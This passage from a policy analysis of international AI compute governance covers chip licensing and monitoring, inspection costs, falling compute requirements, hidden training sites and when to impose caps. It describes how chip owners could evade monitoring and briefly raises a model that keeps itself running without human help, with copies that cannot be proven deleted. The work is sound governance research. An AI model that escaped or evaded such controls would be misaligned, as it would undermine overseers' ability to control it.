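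Scher and colleagues think that owners of current chips could probably get around remote monitoring, or decline to install the software that enables it. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop hardware that could resist a government trying to cheat without being caught. Adding it to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, they see no alternative to having people on site or switching the chips off.

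*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets out the choice between speed and security for several kinds of hardware control.

| Control | How it works | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences on the chip | The chip stops after a set amount of computation unless an authority renews its licence | Within a year | Owners may tamper with the software or forge licences |
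| Limits on connections | Chips cannot exchange enough data to train large models together | Less than a year | Better training methods reduce the data they need to exchange |
| Tamper-proof supervisor | A secure processor records each chip's work and can stop it | Several years | Nobody can deploy it yet |
| Locked models | A trained model works only on approved chips | One to five years | The original developer can still misuse it |

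Licences could in principle reduce the need to search for hidden sites. An H100 licensed for 10²¹ FLOP and running at 40 percent of its rated speed would stop after 29 days, wherever it was. But somebody has to install the licensing software first, and the owner of a hidden chip has no reason to install it. So although licensing is the quickest control on the list, it works on existing chips only after inspectors have found them.

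How much this dispute matters depends partly on the cap. A company that disabled the monitoring on 10,000 chips would need years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give inspectors time to notice, but only three days to exceed a cap of 10²⁴. A light system may therefore be good enough for the higher cap even if Scher and colleagues are right about its weaknesses.

A stricter cap also costs more to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten note that as the cap falls, more people have enough chips to break it. They cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If each site had two resident inspectors, as an American nuclear plant does, those above 10 megawatts would need roughly 700 to 2,700 inspectors, and those above 0.1 megawatts would need 20,000 to 60,000.

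That comparison overstates the difference, because many of these data centres have few AI chips or none. Scher and colleagues also propose moving small clusters into larger facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely. This would reduce the number of inspectors needed but add the cost of new buildings, plus compensation if a government seized the chips.

The compute model in the earlier section left this effect out by assuming the same detection cost *k* at every cap. With *k* and the fine both at 12, the best cap was 5. Suppose instead that *k* is 12 at a cap of 5 but rises by 2.4 for each unit the regulator lowers the cap, and falls by as much for each unit the regulator raises it. The best cap is then about 5.7. This result holds only if harm grows steadily with compute, not if the danger starts at one level.

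## When dangerous models need less compute each year

The calculations so far have treated the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model as fixed. It falls over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of compute to train. The later model scores substantially higher on a broad test of knowledge.

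As training a model of a given capability takes less compute each year, a fixed FLOP cap permits increasingly capable models. The training runs that inspectors most need to catch also get smaller.

### How fast the requirement falls

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things.

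Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, but it holds the training data and model size fixed. The often-quoted factor of 3 comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and other researchers. That analysis covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out most of what developers now do after pre-training.

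Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On that scale, the best models gain about 0.30 points a year beyond what their extra compute explains. To convert this gain into compute, they estimate how steeply capability rises with compute, a slope they call *k*:

yearly reduction factor = exp(0.30/*k*).

Their average *k* of 0.168 gives a factor of about 6, but they could measure the slope in only three families of models, all made by Meta. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50.

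The factor of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, it tracks the least compute that had been enough to reach it. The median level gives a factor of 16, and a weighted average gives nearly 60. Factors for individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000, so a few lines fitted to a handful of models strongly affect the average. One critic called the method unreliable for this reason, but still expected the compute needed to fall roughly thirteenfold over the following year.

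MIRI's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 200. The Epoch AI article gives an overall guess of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

### Would a cap slow it down?

Past rates may not continue under a cap. Some algorithms save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. By the estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), such algorithms account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs at 2023 levels of compute. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, developers would no longer collect the extra savings that come with size. (The experiments behind that estimate used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls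 the extrapolation to 10²³ heroic.)

A cap might also make it harder for followers to catch up. Part of the reason they can do so with so little compute is that developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which they can't do if nobody has built the larger model.

A developer who can't use more compute has more reason to use it efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers whether capabilities might stagnate once compute stopped growing, or whether researchers might turn to algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

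AI systems could do much of that research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The model includes the compute used to run AI researchers, which a training cap wouldn't limit, but leaves out any bottleneck from a shortage of training compute, which a cap would create. The 49 percent is therefore probably too high for a world with a cap.

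A cap on training compute would not directly limit gains from inference. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules based on a model's training become less effective as these gains matter more.

### How a fixed cap fails

Suppose that models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP today, and that this level falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the dangerous level is

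*D* = 10²⁷/*g*ᵗ.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP soon stops covering dangerous models. If the compute needed to train one falls by a factor of three each year (*g* = 3), a developer could legally train one a year later with 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lowering the cap would fix this problem at sites that inspectors can see.

A lower cap would not help with hidden sites. Once the compute needed to train a dangerous model (*D*) falls to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could train one in about four months at a site just small enough for satellites to miss. Lowering the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would not change when this becomes possible.

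| Yearly reduction factor *g* | Time until *D* reaches 4 × 10²⁵ | Time until *D* reaches 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 3 | 2.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 17 months | 3 years |
| 60 | 9 months | 20 months |

The first date would come sooner with better chips, because a hidden site could do more computation with the same power. If chips did 50 percent more work per watt each year, the floor would rise while *D* fell, and at a *g* of 3 they would meet after 2.1 years instead of 2.9. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring must grow over time or be large from the start.

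Finding smaller sites gains less time when progress is faster. If monitors could find sites a tenth as large, the date would come 2.1 years later at a *g* of 3, but only about 7 months later at a *g* of 60. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. One H100, which is more powerful than a consumer chip, performs about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in four months at 40 percent of its rated speed. *D* would fall to that level in 11 years at a *g* of 3 and in three years at a *g* of 60.

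### More people to watch

As training gets cheaper, more people can afford it. In a framework for RAND that also covers falling hardware costs and the spread of knowledge, Sytsma assumes that people try to acquire a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, the number who try grows further beyond the number the authorities are willing to tolerate. The authorities have to police the difference, and may eventually be unable to afford it.

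Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 groups would find a dangerous model worth its cost today, and that the number triples each year. The authorities tolerate five of them and can afford to police 100 others. They run out of money after about 2.1 years, when 105 groups want the model. Export controls that doubled the cost of training might halve the number of interested groups at every date, which would delay the shortfall by about seven and a half months.

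Sytsma therefore expects export controls and rules on cloud access to delay the spread of a capability, but not to stop it permanently. These measures deter groups for whom the capability is barely worth the cost, but do little to discourage a government that values it at many times its cost.

According to Sytsma, a regime fails only when several conditions hold at once, so falling costs alone are not enough. Policy can influence some of these conditions, for instance by making policing cheaper per group as it expands. In the example, if policing 100 times as many groups cost only 10 times as much, a budget that could police 100 groups would be enough for 10,000, and the money would last more than six years.

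### Lowering the cap over time

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The simplest mechanism is a schedule. If cheats can reach five times the cap, dividing the dangerous level by five, as before, gives a starting cap of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If *g* were 3, cutting the cap by a factor of three each year would keep the safety margin constant.

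Cutting the limit to a third of its level each year burdens developers less than it seems to, because better algorithms let them reach the same capability with less compute. They lose the chance to make more capable models and the use of some of the chips they have bought.

The schedule fails if its author guesses *g* wrongly. If *g* is actually 10, the cap exceeds the dangerous level after 16 months, and if it is 60, after about six months. Regulators could instead adjust the cap to measured progress, but the disagreement over past rates suggests they would struggle to measure it quickly. Developers would also know about some improvements before regulators did.

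Detection affects how quickly the cap should fall. In the earlier model with steadily growing harm, the best cap was 5 when both the detection cost *k* and the fine were 12. If benefit, harm and fines depend on capability instead of raw compute, and training becomes three times as efficient, the best cap falls to a third of its old level, about 1.7 units of compute, as long as detection cost stays the same. If smaller runs are twice as expensive to detect, the best cap is 2. More expensive detection therefore makes the best cap looser, but the cap has to come down in both cases. If the danger starts at a particular level of capability, the cap has to fall faster when detection weakens.

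A regulator who doesn't trust any schedule could start with a much stricter cap. Each tenfold cut delays the date when legal runs become dangerous by 2.1 years at a *g* of 3, and by about 7 months at a *g* of 60. At the slower rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would keep legal runs from becoming dangerous for more than six years, but for most of that time it would also forbid models that were still harmless.

### Restricting research

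Slowing algorithmic progress would delay dangerous training at both legal and hidden sites. Suppose restrictions on research cut *g*, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, from 10 to 3. A hidden site would then be unable to train a dangerous model for about 35 months instead of 17. To gain as much time from better detection with *g* still at 10, monitors would have to find sites 34 times smaller.

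Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally, he would restrict only research that increases general capabilities, and he suggests that officials could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can currently advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract attention.

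Researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. If most of the gains come from work on training data, rules on research would also have to cover that work, which is harder to separate from ordinary business than research on new algorithms. If AI systems can do the research, watching human researchers will not achieve much.

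A ban on publishing the methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train would also slow much harmless work in universities and companies, because the same methods make useful models cheaper to train. Restrictions would not undo progress made before they began, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### Controlling what turns a model into harm

Governments could instead accept that dangerous models will spread and focus on what else people need in order to do harm with them. Sytsma recommends using the time that export controls buy to develop safeguards of this kind. For a biological weapon, those needs might include genetic material and laboratory equipment, which could remain scarce after the models become common. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise argues that preventing capabilities from spreading is the wrong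 goal over more than a couple of years, because reproducing them becomes so much cheaper.

This approach works best when there is time to prepare. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that falling costs also help the largest developers, who can use the savings to stay ahead. These developers may therefore encounter a dangerous capability before smaller groups can afford it, and could use their stronger models to prepare defences. A strict cap would give up part of this lead, because it would stop honest developers at a level that those who cheat might later reach.

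It is much less promising for harms that need few physical inputs, such as an attack carried out entirely by software. Barnett is most concerned about a model that can automate AI research or keep itself running without human help. Such a model may need only a few chips to run, even if training it took 10,000 or more. Governments would then have to monitor the chips used to run models as well as those used to train them. Even if a government deleted the model, no known method could prove to another country that every copy was gone.

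The choice between a cap on training compute and later controls depends largely on which harm is most likely. Sytsma and Toner worry mainly about people misusing a model, and there may be several points after training at which to stop them. If a model is dangerous in itself, training may be the last practical point at which to prevent harm.

### How early to act

Barnett argues that governments should act before they are sure that restraint is necessary. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do, so a government might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Some failures could be repaired, such as another country's refusal to allow inspections. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

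The measures he recommends now are mild compared with a cap, and none of them would stop a training run. They include tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

Critics of early regulation worry that it could prevent benefits as well as harms. *Radical Optionality* describes their comparison with nuclear energy, where heavy regulation arguably kept a clean source of power from becoming cheap. Hundreds of thousands of people may have died early from air pollution as a result. A cap imposed too soon could similarly delay medical or scientific advances, and the people who would have benefited might never know.

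This objection is much stronger against an early cap than against early preparation. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds that the risks of automated AI research and the likely acceleration from it are poorly understood, but that some preparation is still justified.

There is also a case for doing safety research during a pause. In Gan's example of two rival countries, the pause remains workable until month 25.5, instead of month 18.9, if both do matching research that the other can verify.

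An invented example shows why people can support preparation and still reject an immediate cap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous model will appear in the next few years and cause a loss of 100. Preparation costs 2 and prevents the loss only if there is some warning, which happens half the time, so it avoids an expected loss of 5. Adding a strict cap would also prevent the loss when there is no warning, which avoids another 5, but it would forgo benefits worth 20. With the other figures unchanged, the cap would be worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous model were above 40 percent, or if the loss were above 400.
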